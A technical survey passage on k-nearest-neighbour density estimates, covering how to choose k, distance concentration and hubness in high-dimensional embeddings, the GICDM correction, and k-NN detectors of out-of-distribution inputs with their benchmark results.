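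The 2022 version instead varies k with the query, because no single k suits both dense and sparse regions. Zhao and Lai count the reference points within a fixed distance a of the query, raise this count to the power 4/(d + 4) and round down to get k. In two dimensions, a count of 1,000 gives k = 100 and a count of 50 gives k = 13. If the count is below a cut-off, the estimate is zero. This estimator attains the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor in one special case.

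Neither repair determines whether a particular point has support. In 20 dimensions, the theorem on total error applies only if the adaptive estimator's cut-off is at least 64, so a query with 63 training examples within distance a would get a density of zero. The choice of a affects which queries get a zero, though not the convergence rate, so the user has to decide what counts as close, much as with a threshold on the radius. Zhao and Lai's simulations, with 5,000 repetitions per setting, agree well with their predicted rates but cover only one and two dimensions.

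### Why the radius looks more precise than the density

In the earlier example with k = 20 in 20 dimensions, chance shifted the radius by about 1% but the density by about a fifth. The density estimate is proportional to $1/r_k^d$, so the relative noise in the radius is about $1/(d\sqrt{k})$, d times smaller than that in the density.

As the dimension grows, the noise in the radius and the effect of real density differences on it shrink by the same factor, so the radius doesn't become a more reliable guide to density. If one point has twice the density of another, its radius is shorter by a factor of 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 512. Measured in units of noise, the difference is about $0.69\sqrt{k}$ in every case, so how clearly the two points can be told apart depends only on k.

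We can turn this into the chance of ranking two points correctly if we assume that the density is even inside each ball and that the two balls don't overlap. If one point has twice the density of the other, it has the shorter radius 67% of the time with k = 1, 86% with k = 5 and 98% with k = 20. If its density is only 10% higher, k = 20 gives the right order 62% of the time, and it takes k = 1,000 to reach 98%. Small values of k can therefore separate dense regions from sparse ones, but they can't reliably rank points of similar density.

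Chance is more likely to change a point's verdict when its radius is close to the threshold. In an earlier example, the threshold was 0.60, and points with radii of 0.59 and 0.61 received opposite verdicts. If the data vary in 20 directions, those two radii correspond to densities that differ by a factor of about two. For a point whose typical radius is 0.59, chance would push the radius above 0.60 in about 7% of reference sets with k = 20 and about 23% with k = 5. These figures account for noise but not for any bias.

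### What a fixed k can estimate

A small k that does not grow with n can still give accurate averages over many points. The standard example is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals the average of minus the logarithm of the density. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator calculates the k-NN density at each reference point, using the other points as neighbours, and averages minus the logarithm of the results. It then adds the correction

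$$\ln k - \psi(k)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm. The correction is 0.577 for k = 1 and 0.025 for k = 20.

The method works because it averages out most of the noise and corrects for bias separately. With k = 5, the logarithm of a single density estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.47, however large the reference set is. Averaging over 1,000 points reduces this to about 0.015 if their neighbourhoods barely overlap. Taking the logarithm also introduces a bias, but when the density is even inside the ball, this bias depends only on k and n, so the estimator can remove it without knowing the density. Neither step helps with the density at a single point, because there is nothing to average over.

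Singh and Póczos show that, for a fixed k, the variance of such averages falls in proportion to 1/n, while their bound on the bias rises with k. They conclude that letting k grow cannot improve the worst-case convergence rate. Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, prove that for any fixed k the entropy estimate converges at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, even if the density comes arbitrarily close to zero. They avoid edge effects by working on a torus, a space that wraps around and so has no boundary. *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (2021) shows that even with k = 1 the estimate converges to the true entropy if the data are bounded.

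However, *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) presents evidence that a fixed k inflates the variance compared with a k that grows with n. This is compatible with the results above, because a constant factor in the variance doesn't change the convergence rate. The best k also depends on the purpose of the calculation. Singh and Póczos mention experiments by Pérez-Cruz in which k = 1 was best for estimating such averages, but a k as large as n/2 was best for certain hypothesis tests based on them. They suggest that low variance matters more than low bias in a test.

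High dimensions remain difficult even with averaging. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) derives an error of order $n^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d}$ for the entropy of bounded data, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50,000 points, both terms are about 0.004 in two dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the second term is 0.58, and halving it would take about a million times as many points.

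## What do high dimensions do to nearest-neighbour estimates?

As data vary in more directions, the distances from a query to all the reference points become nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. A few reference points also become neighbours of a great many others, which is called hubness. Both effects depend on how the data are distributed, so the ambient dimension of an embedding is not enough to tell how strong they are.

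### Why distances become nearly equal

The squared distance between two points is a sum of squared differences, one for each coordinate. When many independent coordinates contribute, their chance variations mostly cancel, and the sum is nearly the same for every pair of points. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the size of the effect for m independent coordinates with the same distribution. The standard deviation of the distance, as a fraction of its mean, is about

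$$\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{m}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in a single coordinate. For points from a standard bell curve, this is about 41% in 3 dimensions and 4% in 300. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plot 10,000 distances between such points. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances is below 20 and most are around 25.

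The table gives approximate distances from one query to 10,000 reference points with this distribution. The query is at a typical distance from the centre.

| Dimensions | Nearest | 20th | 200th | Median | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 27.7 |

In 3 dimensions, the farthest point is almost 50 times as far away as the nearest. In 300 dimensions, it is only 1.3 times as far away, and raising k from 20 to 200 increases the distance to the k-th neighbour by just 3%.

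*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the general condition for this effect. The condition applies to the distance between a random query and a random data point, raised to a fixed power p. If the variance of this quantity divided by the square of its mean shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, then for any ε > 0 the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest, with probability approaching 1. The theorem does not require independent coordinates, and it gives no rate of convergence. In the paper's simulations with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about $10^7$ times as far as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20.

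Ranking points by radius can still work when distances concentrate, because the sampling noise shrinks too. In the 300-dimensional example with k = 20, sampling noise shifts the radius by only about 0.3%. Other errors may not shrink. If compressing the stored embeddings changed distances by 3%, the error would be as large as the gap between the distances to the 20th and 200th neighbours.

### Data whose distances stay different

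Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove the converse of this theorem. For a large enough sample, distances concentrate only if the relative variance shrinks to zero. Otherwise, near and far points remain distinguishable in any number of dimensions.

They then apply the result to a common model of correlated data, in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates and each coordinate also has its own independent noise. With a single factor y, the relative variance of the squared length approaches

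$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y^2)}{\left(E(y^2) + N/A\right)^2}$$

where N is the total noise variance over all coordinates and A is the sum of the squared weights with which the factor enters them. Suppose y follows a standard bell curve and each coordinate has noise of variance 1. If the factor enters every coordinate with weight 1, the relative variance stays at 0.5, however many coordinates there are. If it enters only 1% of them, the value is about 0.0002, and the distances are nearly equal. Extra coordinates therefore do harm when they add mostly noise. Durrant and Kabán also construct examples in which the number of factors grows without limit and the distances still do not concentrate, because the coordinates remain strongly correlated.

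Beyer and colleagues describe two further exceptions. Data that lie on a plane behave like two-dimensional data, even when each point has 100 coordinates. The other exception is when the data form well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one. The points in that cluster are clearly closer to the query than the rest, but they are all at similar distances from it, so the sensible answer is the whole cluster rather than one nearest point.

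Embeddings from a classifier often resemble this case, with one or more clusters per category. But the exception covers only queries that fall inside a cluster. For a query outside every cluster, the theorem applies to its distances to the clusters, which tend to become equal. The radius can still be large enough to mark the input as unfamiliar, but the category of its nearest neighbours is weak evidence of what it resembles.

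The choice of k also affects how much contrast remains. Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each reduced to 64 colour measurements. For 15% of queries, at least half of all the images were within three times the distance of the nearest neighbour. For 50% of queries, at least half were within three times the distance of the 10th neighbour. A larger k moves the radius towards the distance of an average image, which makes a close match harder to recognise.

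### Why some points become everyone's neighbour

The k-occurrence of a point x, written $O_k(x)$, is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average k-occurrence is always k, because each point has k neighbours, but in high dimensions the counts become very uneven. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this with the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few values are very high. For 10,000 points drawn from a normal distribution and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

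The points with high counts, the hubs, were those closest to the centre. In 3 dimensions, a point's distance from the centre had almost no relation to its count, but in 20 dimensions the Spearman correlation was −0.88. This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between points x and y is about $\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2$, where $\|x\|$ and $\|y\|$ are their distances from the centre. The nearest x to a given y is therefore usually one with a small $\|x\|$, whatever direction y lies in.

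Applying this to the example with 10,000 points in 300 dimensions gives these approximate values for three reference points:

| Position | Distance from centre | $r_{20}$ | $O_{20}$ | $O_{200}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations closer than typical | 15.9 | 21.1 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Typical | 17.3 | 22.0 | 4 | 75 |
| Two standard deviations farther than typical | 18.7 | 23.0 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |

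With k = 20, a typical point appears in only 4 neighbour lists, although the average is 20, because hubs fill most of the places. The outermost of the three points usually appears in none, making it an antihub. Raising k to 200 puts nearly every point in at least one list, but the counts even out slowly, with the typical point's count rising from a fifth of the average to a little over a third.

Centrality is one case of a more general cause of hubness. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) adopt the explanation of Low and colleagues (2013), who attribute hubness to density gradients. Where the density rises in some direction, a point has more potential neighbours on that side, so points in denser regions appear in more neighbour lists. An edge has the same effect because all the neighbours of a point at the edge lie further in, and in high dimensions almost every point is near an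 edge. Points spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere have no gradient, edge or central member. Salvy and colleagues found no hubness in 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions, but found it clearly in the same number of points drawn from a bell curve.

On most of the 50 real datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, a point's k-occurrence depended more on its distance from the nearest cluster's centre than on its distance from the centre of the whole dataset.

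### What happens to the k-NN radius near a hub or an antihub

The radius is shorter for a query near a hub than for one near an antihub. In the example, $r_{20}$ is 21.1 at the most central of the three reference points and 23.0 at the outermost. Radovanović and colleagues also show that, in two real datasets with k = 20, points with low k-occurrence tended to have a long radius. A detector that uses the radius therefore tends to rate antihubs as poorly supported, even though they are training examples. If a new input nearly duplicates an antihub, its radius is tiny at k = 1 but about as long as the antihub's at k = 20.

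In a bell curve, these radii still rank the points correctly because the density is higher towards the centre, but almost no data lie there. In the 300-dimensional example, the nearest of the 10,000 reference points to the centre is about 14.7 away. The centre's $r_{20}$ is still only 15.3, compared with 22.0 at a typical reference point. A threshold that accepts 95% of the reference points would be about 22.8, so it would also accept the centre, even though the centre is unlike any training example.

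Radovanović and colleagues describe hubs as lying in low-density regions, meaning that a random point is unlikely to be so close to the centre. Density per unit of volume, which the k-NN formula estimates, is nevertheless highest near the centre. Random points rarely land there because, in 300 dimensions, vastly more space lies farther out. So even an exact density could be misleading if the aim is to recognise inputs that resemble typical training examples.

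Dividing every embedding by its length prevents this mistake, because the centre of a sphere is not on its surface. But normalising does not distribute the points uniformly. When Salvy and colleagues normalised the embeddings they studied, the average share of antihubs fell from 20% to 12%. For ImageNet pictures encoded with DINOv2, the share stayed at 10%.

Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) seem to find otherwise in *Down with the Hierarchy*. They counted how often a search program visited each stored point. The counts became more lopsided with dimension for datasets that use Euclidean distance, but not dramatically so for those that use cosine distance, even at 1,536 dimensions. However, they compared different datasets, while Salvy and colleagues compared the same embeddings before and after normalisation, which is better evidence about the effect of normalisation.

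### Hubs in image, music and language embeddings

Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in 17 combinations of encoder and dataset. They applied four image encoders to CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN Bedroom, and an audio encoder, CLAP, to the Free Music Archive. With k = 5, they recorded the share of antihubs and how often the top 1% of points appeared in neighbour lists compared with the average point. Without hubness, they would expect less than 1% antihubs and a ratio slightly above 2.

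| Encoder | Coordinates | Antihubs | Top 1%, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 20–31% | 9.8–16.6 |
| Inceptionv3 | 2,048 | 20–28% | 5.7–12.9 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 10–14% | 4.4–6.5 |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 20–26% | 8.0–10.1 |
| CLAP (music) | 1,024 | 9% | 4.9 |

Even with DINOv2, the least affected image encoder, at least one in ten training pictures appeared in no neighbour list. One bedroom picture appeared in 62 lists, many of them for pictures that had little in common with it.

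Language models show similar effects. Nielsen and colleagues compared the final-layer vectors that five language models assign to short passages, using 50,000 passages from each of three text collections. Distances between passages concentrated to some degree in all five models, and hubs appeared as neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Hubs can also appear when distances do not concentrate. This happened in Olmo, Mistral and Llama among the vectors that represent single vocabulary items. For most models, the hubs among these vectors were junk items such as long runs of spaces.

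However, hubs are not always errors. Nielsen and colleagues also ranked vocabulary items by the probability a model assigns to each as the next word. The hubs were common items such as "the" and the comma, which are often the correct prediction. On one text collection, the model Pythia was correct 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not.

### Correcting for hubs

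Salvy and colleagues wanted to repair the scores used to evaluate generative models. Many of these scores count a generated point as realistic if it lies within the k-NN radius of some real point. To show how this can fail, they placed real points on two high-dimensional spheres, in a 60/40 split, and generated points on another two, with the radii and proportions swapped. The real and generated points do not overlap, so every score should be zero, but none of the standard scores was zero in high dimensions.

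The near-right angles explain the failure. Suppose real points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and generated points on a smaller sphere of radius 0.8 with the same centre. Two real points are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while a real point and a generated point are typically √(1 + 0.64) ≈ 1.28 apart. The generated points are closer to the real ones than the real ones are to each other, so they fall inside the real points' balls.

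The correction starts from an older method for image search, the Iterative Contextual Dissimilarity Measure (ICDM). For each real point i, it calculates $\mu_i$, the mean distance to the K nearest real points, and then rescales every distance:

$$d'_{ij} = d_{ij} \, \frac{\bar{\mu}}{\sqrt{\mu_i \mu_j}}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of all the $\mu_i$. If a hub's mean distance is 20% below average, the correction increases its distance to an average point by about 12%, which makes the hub a less likely neighbour. The program repeats the step with the new distances until all the means match. In 16 image settings, every mean was within 0.17% of the average after ten rounds. Salvy and colleagues compared eight options, including no correction, and ICDM gave the lowest hubness in all 17 combinations. Antihubs almost disappeared, and the average ratio for the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 1.7.

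A generated point also needs a scaling factor. The extension, GICDM, sets this factor so that the point's mean distance to its real neighbours is the same as for real points. On its own, this would make every generated point look realistic, wherever it was. GICDM therefore also compares the point's factor with those of its real neighbours, and discards the point if the difference is larger than it is for 95% of real points.

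The check uses two values of K, one ten times the other, because a single value can miss generated points in an empty centre. For data drawn from a bell curve, there is a dimension at which a typical data point is as far from its K-th neighbour as it is from the centre. At that dimension, a generated point at the centre has an ordinary scaling factor and passes the check. The dimension depends on K, so a point that passes by coincidence at one value should fail at the other.

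With all these steps, every score in the two-sphere test stayed at zero. On a published set of 30 synthetic checks, the best realism score passed 23 instead of 18, and the best score for how fully the generated data cover the real data passed 22 instead of 18. Part of this gain depends on a judgement about what support means, because Salvy and colleagues changed the pass criterion of one check so that, in 64 dimensions, generated points too close to the centre of a bell curve count as unrealistic. That check is one of the two checks of score behaviour that the correction consistently improved.

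The comparison with human judgement does not depend on that choice. Volunteers tried to tell real pictures from those of various generators, and their error rate indicates how realistic the generated pictures were. With DINOv3 embeddings, the correction raised the correlation between the best realism score and this error rate from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet. With DINOv2, which has less hubness, the changes were small. The correction often worsened agreement with the volunteers for scores that a few unusual real pictures can distort. It also cannot help when real and generated data differ in only one of many coordinates, because that difference has little effect on the Euclidean distance.

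The correction makes the estimated density equal at every training point, which is a drawback for measuring local support. This happens because the correction makes all the mean distances $\mu_i$ equal, and Salvy and colleagues prove that $\mu_i$ gives a density estimate much like the k-NN estimate. The corrected distances may still help to decide whether a new point belongs with the data at all, but finding which training points are in dense regions requires the original distances or the scaling factors.

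### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

The usual estimators of the intrinsic dimension rely on the fact that a ball in a high-dimensional region needs to grow only slightly to take in more neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator, which Radovanović and colleagues used, turns this into a formula:

$$\hat{s}_k = \left( \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k}{r_j} \right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance to the j-th neighbour. If the logarithms average 0.05, the estimate is 20.

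This estimate of dimension also depends on k, with the same trade-off between noise and bias as the density estimate. Averaging over many points removes most of the noise but leaves the bias. In the 300-dimensional bell curve with 10,000 points, the average estimate for a typical query would be about 90 with k = 20, 70 with k = 200 and 50 with k = 2,000. In a 20-dimensional bell curve, it would be about 16 with k = 20 and 14 with k = 200. This fits Schulte and Rügamer's finding that such estimates fall further short of the true dimension as it rises.

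Noise can instead raise the dimension estimate. If embeddings lie near a curved sheet but scatter slightly around it in all directions, the differences between points in a very small ball are mostly scatter, and the estimate approaches the ambient dimension. A larger ball gives a value closer to the dimension of the sheet. There may therefore be no single correct value, and a published estimate is hard to interpret without its k and the size of the reference set.

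Subject to these reservations, the estimated dimension of real data is usually far below the number of coordinates. Among the 50 datasets of Radovanović and colleagues, a set of handwritten digits with 216 measurements each had an estimated dimension of 8, and a set of film reviews with 11,885 word counts each had an estimated dimension of 55. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that consistently found neural-network embeddings concentrated on structures with few dimensions.

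Yu and colleagues calculate the dimension from held-out examples because the embeddings of training examples are no longer an independent sample once the network has been trained on them. A k-NN density estimate usually relies on those training embeddings. If training has packed them more tightly than those of new examples of the same kind, a threshold set on their radii will reject more familiar inputs than intended.

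### How far a low intrinsic dimension helps

A low intrinsic dimension preserves contrast between distances and makes a finite sample more representative. Yu and colleagues use a bound on the gap between a sample of n embeddings and their true distribution. The bound shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/s}$, where s is a form of intrinsic dimension.

Hubness also follows the intrinsic dimension, so it is weaker in real embeddings than one would expect from their number of coordinates. Across the 50 datasets, hubness had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but raises the intrinsic dimension by removing the correlations between coordinates. For the handwritten digits, this shuffling raised the skewness of the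 k-occurrences from 0.8 to 5.5.

The DINOv2 results suggest that the embeddings' low effective dimension reduces hubness but does not eliminate it. By a rough calculation, if 50,000 points were drawn from a normal distribution that varied independently in all 1,024 directions, about 60% would be antihubs for k = 5. The measured share was 10–14%, which suggests that the data vary in far fewer directions, but evidently still enough to produce hubs. Dropping coordinates would help only if it removed some of the directions in which the data vary, which would also discard information about the inputs.

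Collecting more data is not a practical remedy for hubness either. Radovanović and colleagues note that if the dimension stays fixed while the number of points grows without end, hubness disappears in all the settings that theorists have studied, because each neighbourhood eventually becomes so small that the density hardly changes inside it. But the earlier convergence rates imply that in 20 dimensions, neighbourhoods shrink far too slowly for this to help. Salvy and colleagues argue that a larger sample cannot remove hubness because the density gradients belong to the distribution itself, but this is too strong as a statement about the limit.

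## Which k works when the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs?

Published detectors of unfamiliar inputs use values of k from 1 to 1,000. A good value depends on the size and make-up of the reference set. Within a single experiment, though, detection often changes little over a wide range of k. The encoder and the scaling of its embeddings have usually mattered more than the choice of k.

### Early results with k = 1

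Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an input's k-NN radius in several layers of a classifier. They divided each radius by the average radius of the training examples in that layer, so that layers with large distances would not dominate. They then averaged the results and treated inputs with a high average as out-of-distribution. They trained the classifiers with label smoothing, which replaces a target such as "100% cat" with a slightly less certain one, because this draws examples of the same category closer together.

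AUROC fell steadily but only slightly as k grew on the two pairs of datasets where they varied k. They recommended k = 1, which also makes the search faster in most software.

Their theory applies to much larger values of k. They prove that, with high probability, the radius ranks two points correctly if their densities differ by more than

$$C\left(\frac{C_{\delta,n}}{\sqrt{k}} + \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}\right)$$

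where C depends on the density and $C_{\delta,n}$ is the constant from Dasgupta and Kpotufe's upper bound. As with that bound, the required k can exceed the size of the reference set. It must be at least $C_{\delta,n}^2$, which is about 77,000 for 60,000 points in two dimensions and a 5% probability of failure. The case for k = 1 therefore rests on the experiments alone.

Those experiments gave very uneven results. With a classifier trained on pictures of clothing, the detector recognised handwritten digits as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 99.7%. With one trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for photographs of house numbers was 38.1%, which is worse than guessing. The house numbers tended to lie closer to the training data than new CIFAR-10 pictures did. On the same pair of datasets, Sun and colleagues later reached 95.48% with a stronger network, normalised embeddings and k = 50. The change in k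 alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since k had little effect in the earlier sweep.

### The deep nearest-neighbour detector

Most current k-NN detectors follow the procedure that Sun and colleagues published in 2022. The detector embeds the input, normalises the embedding, finds $r_k$ and compares it with the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Sun and colleagues considered k values of 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. They used a validation procedure from earlier work on OOD detection to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) and 1,000 for ImageNet.

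Sun and colleagues mainly compared the k-NN radius with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest category, relative to how widely the training data spread in each direction. Unlike the k-NN radius, the Mahalanobis distance assumes that the embeddings in each category follow a normal distribution and that these distributions all have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested individual categories and found that their embeddings were not normally distributed.

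The table shows FPR95 followed by AUROC, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar pictures for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. Contrastive training teaches the network to place examples of the same category close together and those of different categories far apart. In the rows for contrastively trained networks, the Mahalanobis column shows SSD+, a version of the method designed for them.

| Training data and method | k | k-NN radius | Mahalanobis distance | Energy score |
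|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 50 | 29.15% / 94.55% | 37.94% / 86.50% | 38.02% / 93.05% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 50 | 11.07% / 97.93% | 16.52% / 97.15% | – |
| CIFAR-100, contrastive | 200 | 37.27% / 89.63% | 43.44% / 88.97% | – |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1,000 | 54.68% / 84.37% | 87.43% / 55.47% | 58.41% / 86.17% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 1,000 | 38.47% / 90.91% | 63.24% / 80.09% | – |

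The k-NN radius beat the Mahalanobis distance in every row, with by far the largest margin on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger margin to ImageNet's thousand categories and more complex data, which make the Mahalanobis distance's assumption of bell-shaped clouds less plausible.

The comparison with the energy score is less clear. This score combines the classifier's raw category scores into one number, so it needs neither stored training examples nor a choice of k. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the k-NN radius had the better FPR95 but the worse AUROC. Its FPR95 advantage came entirely from Textures, one of the four test sets, where it accepted 10.90% of the unfamiliar pictures and the energy score accepted 53.72%. On the other three sets, which show plants, animals and scenes, the k-NN radius accepted 69% on average and the energy score 60%. The energy score would have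 been the better choice for a user who expects unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar textures.

### Normalisation, layer and training

Sun and colleagues also varied the other parts of the detector, using the ImageNet network with contrastive training. Normalising the embeddings lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.47%. Without normalisation, the detector must therefore have accepted more than 99% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with the 95% that a detector guessing at random would accept.

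The failure occurs because familiar inputs tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Familiar inputs can therefore have the larger radii. Dividing each embedding by its length removes this effect.

Searching for neighbours among the 2,048-coordinate embeddings from the penultimate layer worked better on all four test sets than searching among the 128-coordinate outputs of the projection head, a small network that contrastive training adds after that layer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smaller vectors had lost useful information.

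Contrastive training lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 54.68% to 38.47%. ReAct, a technique that limits unusually large values in the embeddings, lowered it further to 26.45%. The detector also worked with a different type of network, a vision transformer, accepting fewer unfamiliar pictures than the Mahalanobis distance did on all four sets.

A good k does not make up for a poor representation. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies nearest neighbours to raw pixels, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar. Raising k from 5 to 15 increased AUROC from 52.9% to 54.2%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

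### Why the best k fell from 1,000 to 10

The most informative result about k comes from Sun and colleagues, who got the best detection with k = 1,000 when they searched all the ImageNet training pictures and with k = 10 when they searched only 1% of them. In both cases, k was about 0.08% of the number of pictures searched.

Keeping k/n fixed keeps the ball roughly the same size, because random sampling thins out all regions by the same proportion. With k = 1,000 in the smaller reference set, the ball would have had to contain as many points as about 78 complete categories.

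A smaller k also makes the density estimate noisier. By the earlier $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule, its standard deviation rises from about 3% to about 32%. Yet FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%, and it fell slightly on the network with ordinary training. Most familiar and unfamiliar pictures evidently differ in estimated density by much more than a third. The noise would matter more for ranking two familiar pictures with similar support, which these tests do not measure.

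The result also differs from the theory of density estimation. For data that vary in 20 directions, the rate $n^{4/(4+d)}$ implies that k should fall only from 1,000 to about 460 when the reference set shrinks to 1% of its size. That rate is designed to bring the estimate as close as possible to the true density. A detector only has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the best ball size for this probably depends on how the encoder arranges the categories, which does not change when the reference set is sampled.

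Category size could also explain this result. A category has about 1,300 pictures in the full ImageNet training set and 13 in the 1% sample, so the best k was a little below the size of a category both times. Once k exceeds the size of a category, even a query in the middle of that category has some of its k nearest neighbours in other categories, and its radius can jump as it did for the isolated group of ten in the earlier example. Random sampling cannot distinguish this explanation from a fixed k/n, because it reduces n and the category sizes by the same factor.

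| Reference set | n | Chosen k | k/n | Pictures per category | k ÷ category size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 500 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 0.08% | 1,300 | 78% |
| ImageNet, 1% sample | 12,800 | 10 | 0.08% | 13 | 78% |

Neither share carries over between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training pictures, but the chosen k was four times as large for CIFAR-100, where the categories are ten times smaller. The rule that k should shrink in proportion to the reference set therefore applies to samples of a given dataset with a given encoder, and does not give a starting value for a new dataset. Even for ImageNet the rule is approximate, because Sun and colleagues tried no values between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 20.

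### Sweeps in other kinds of data

Later experiments show why k = 1 can be risky. *Beyond Known Fakes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest neighbours to detect AI-generated images. The reference set contains 3,000 images from one generator, Stable Diffusion. Each test image is also passed through Stable Diffusion, which leaves characteristic traces in the image. A real photograph then resembles the reference images, while an image from another generator tends to remain farther from them because it also carries that generator's traces.

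Wang and colleagues tried k = 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Accuracy was clearly worse at k = 1 and much the same at the other values. Some reference images were outliers, and fake images that landed near one had a short distance to their nearest neighbour, so the detector classified them as real photographs. With k = 10, a single outlier is not enough to make the region around it look dense.

This failure may be more common in Wang and colleagues' setting than in others, because they reduce the embeddings to two dimensions before the search. In two dimensions, a query can easily land right next to an outlier. Distance concentration makes such accidental near-matches much less likely in high dimensions. That could help explain why k = 1 worked for Bahri and colleagues, who also averaged over several layers.

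In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) found that k = 10 worked best in object detection. Du trained a network to find objects in 16,551 photographs and mapped each object to a point on a sphere with 16 coordinates. AUROC was 72.11% for k = 1, 73.45% for k = 10 and 70.41% for k = 200. FPR95 was lowest at k = 10 (69.29%) and highest at k = 200 (75.96%). The differences between k = 1 and k = 50 were small, and FPR95 did not improve smoothly towards the best value, so the exact optimum may partly be chance. The unfamiliar data in this sweep were noisy versions of familiar photographs, so k = 10 may not be the best choice for detecting new types of object.

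*Far Away in the Deep Space*, which looks for unfamiliar objects in driving scenes, uses the nearest three of 100,000 stored features. That is 0.003% of the reference set, about one twenty-sixth of the share that Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet. Performance fell when k was above 3, and the best k depended only slightly on the size of the reference set.

How that study builds its reference set probably explains part of the difference. It selects features from each category to cover the available variety, which removes many near-duplicates from dense regions. As a result, k/n no longer reflects the fraction of training examples near an input. The distance to the nearest few features still shows whether the training data contained anything similar, while a larger k mainly adds less similar features.

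The best k can also differ between datasets when the network design stays the same. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used k = 5 for a network trained on 31 spoken English keywords and k = 100 for one trained on six kinds of human sound, such as coughs and sneezes. They don't report a sweep over k or explain how they chose these values, so the twentyfold difference is hard to interpret. For the human sounds, changing the network design from MobileNet to EfficientNet lowered average FPR95 from 43.94% to 16.71%. It also reduced the advantage over ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's outputs, from 20 points to almost nothing.

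Other sweeps found that k had little effect within a moderate range. In *GOOD* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to create unfamiliar training images, AUROC stayed around 96.2% for every k from 50 to 500. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) also reports fairly stable results for moderate k. Its method improved more from measuring distance only along the coordinates that matter most for the predicted category than from changing k, unless it kept too few coordinates.

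These sweeps suggest a lower and an upper limit for k. It should be large enough that a few outliers, mislabelled examples or near-duplicates cannot make a region look well supported, and small enough that all k nearest neighbours of a typical familiar input lie within its own cluster. The exact choice hardly matters when the clusters are large and the reference set is clean, because the two limits are then far apart. If some clusters are very small, there may be no single k that satisfies both conditions, which is one motivation for methods that adapt k automatically.

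The limits also depend on which inputs the user counts as unfamiliar. Most of these tests use whole datasets of unfamiliar inputs, many of them quite different from the training data. Average scores may therefore barely change even if a large k makes the detector reject every member of a small but legitimate subgroup.

### From leading method to baseline

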